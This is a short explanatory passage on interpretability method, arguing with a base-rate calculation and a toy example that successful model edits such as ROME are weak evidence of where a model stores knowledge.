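A successful edit supports a claim about location only if the edit would probably have failed elsewhere. In the experiment with single heads, edits to about 21% of randomly chosen heads worked. Success therefore multiplies the odds that the edited head is the right one by at most 1/0.21, or 4.8, and only by that much if editing the right head always works. If exactly one of the 1,024 heads were right and someone picked a head at random, a successful edit would raise the chance that they had found it from 0.1% to at most about 0.5%. Success with a method like ROME is very weak evidence of location, because ROME works in almost every layer.

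Edits can succeed in many places because later layers use the combined output of earlier ones. Suppose an output score is 5 times one unit's activation plus 0.5 times another's. Raising the first unit by 2 or the second by 20 increases the score by 10. A researcher who checked only the output would call both edits successful, although the score is ten times as sensitive to the first unit. Comparing the smallest dose that works at each location would show this difference, provided the researcher looked equally hard for a good edit at every location.
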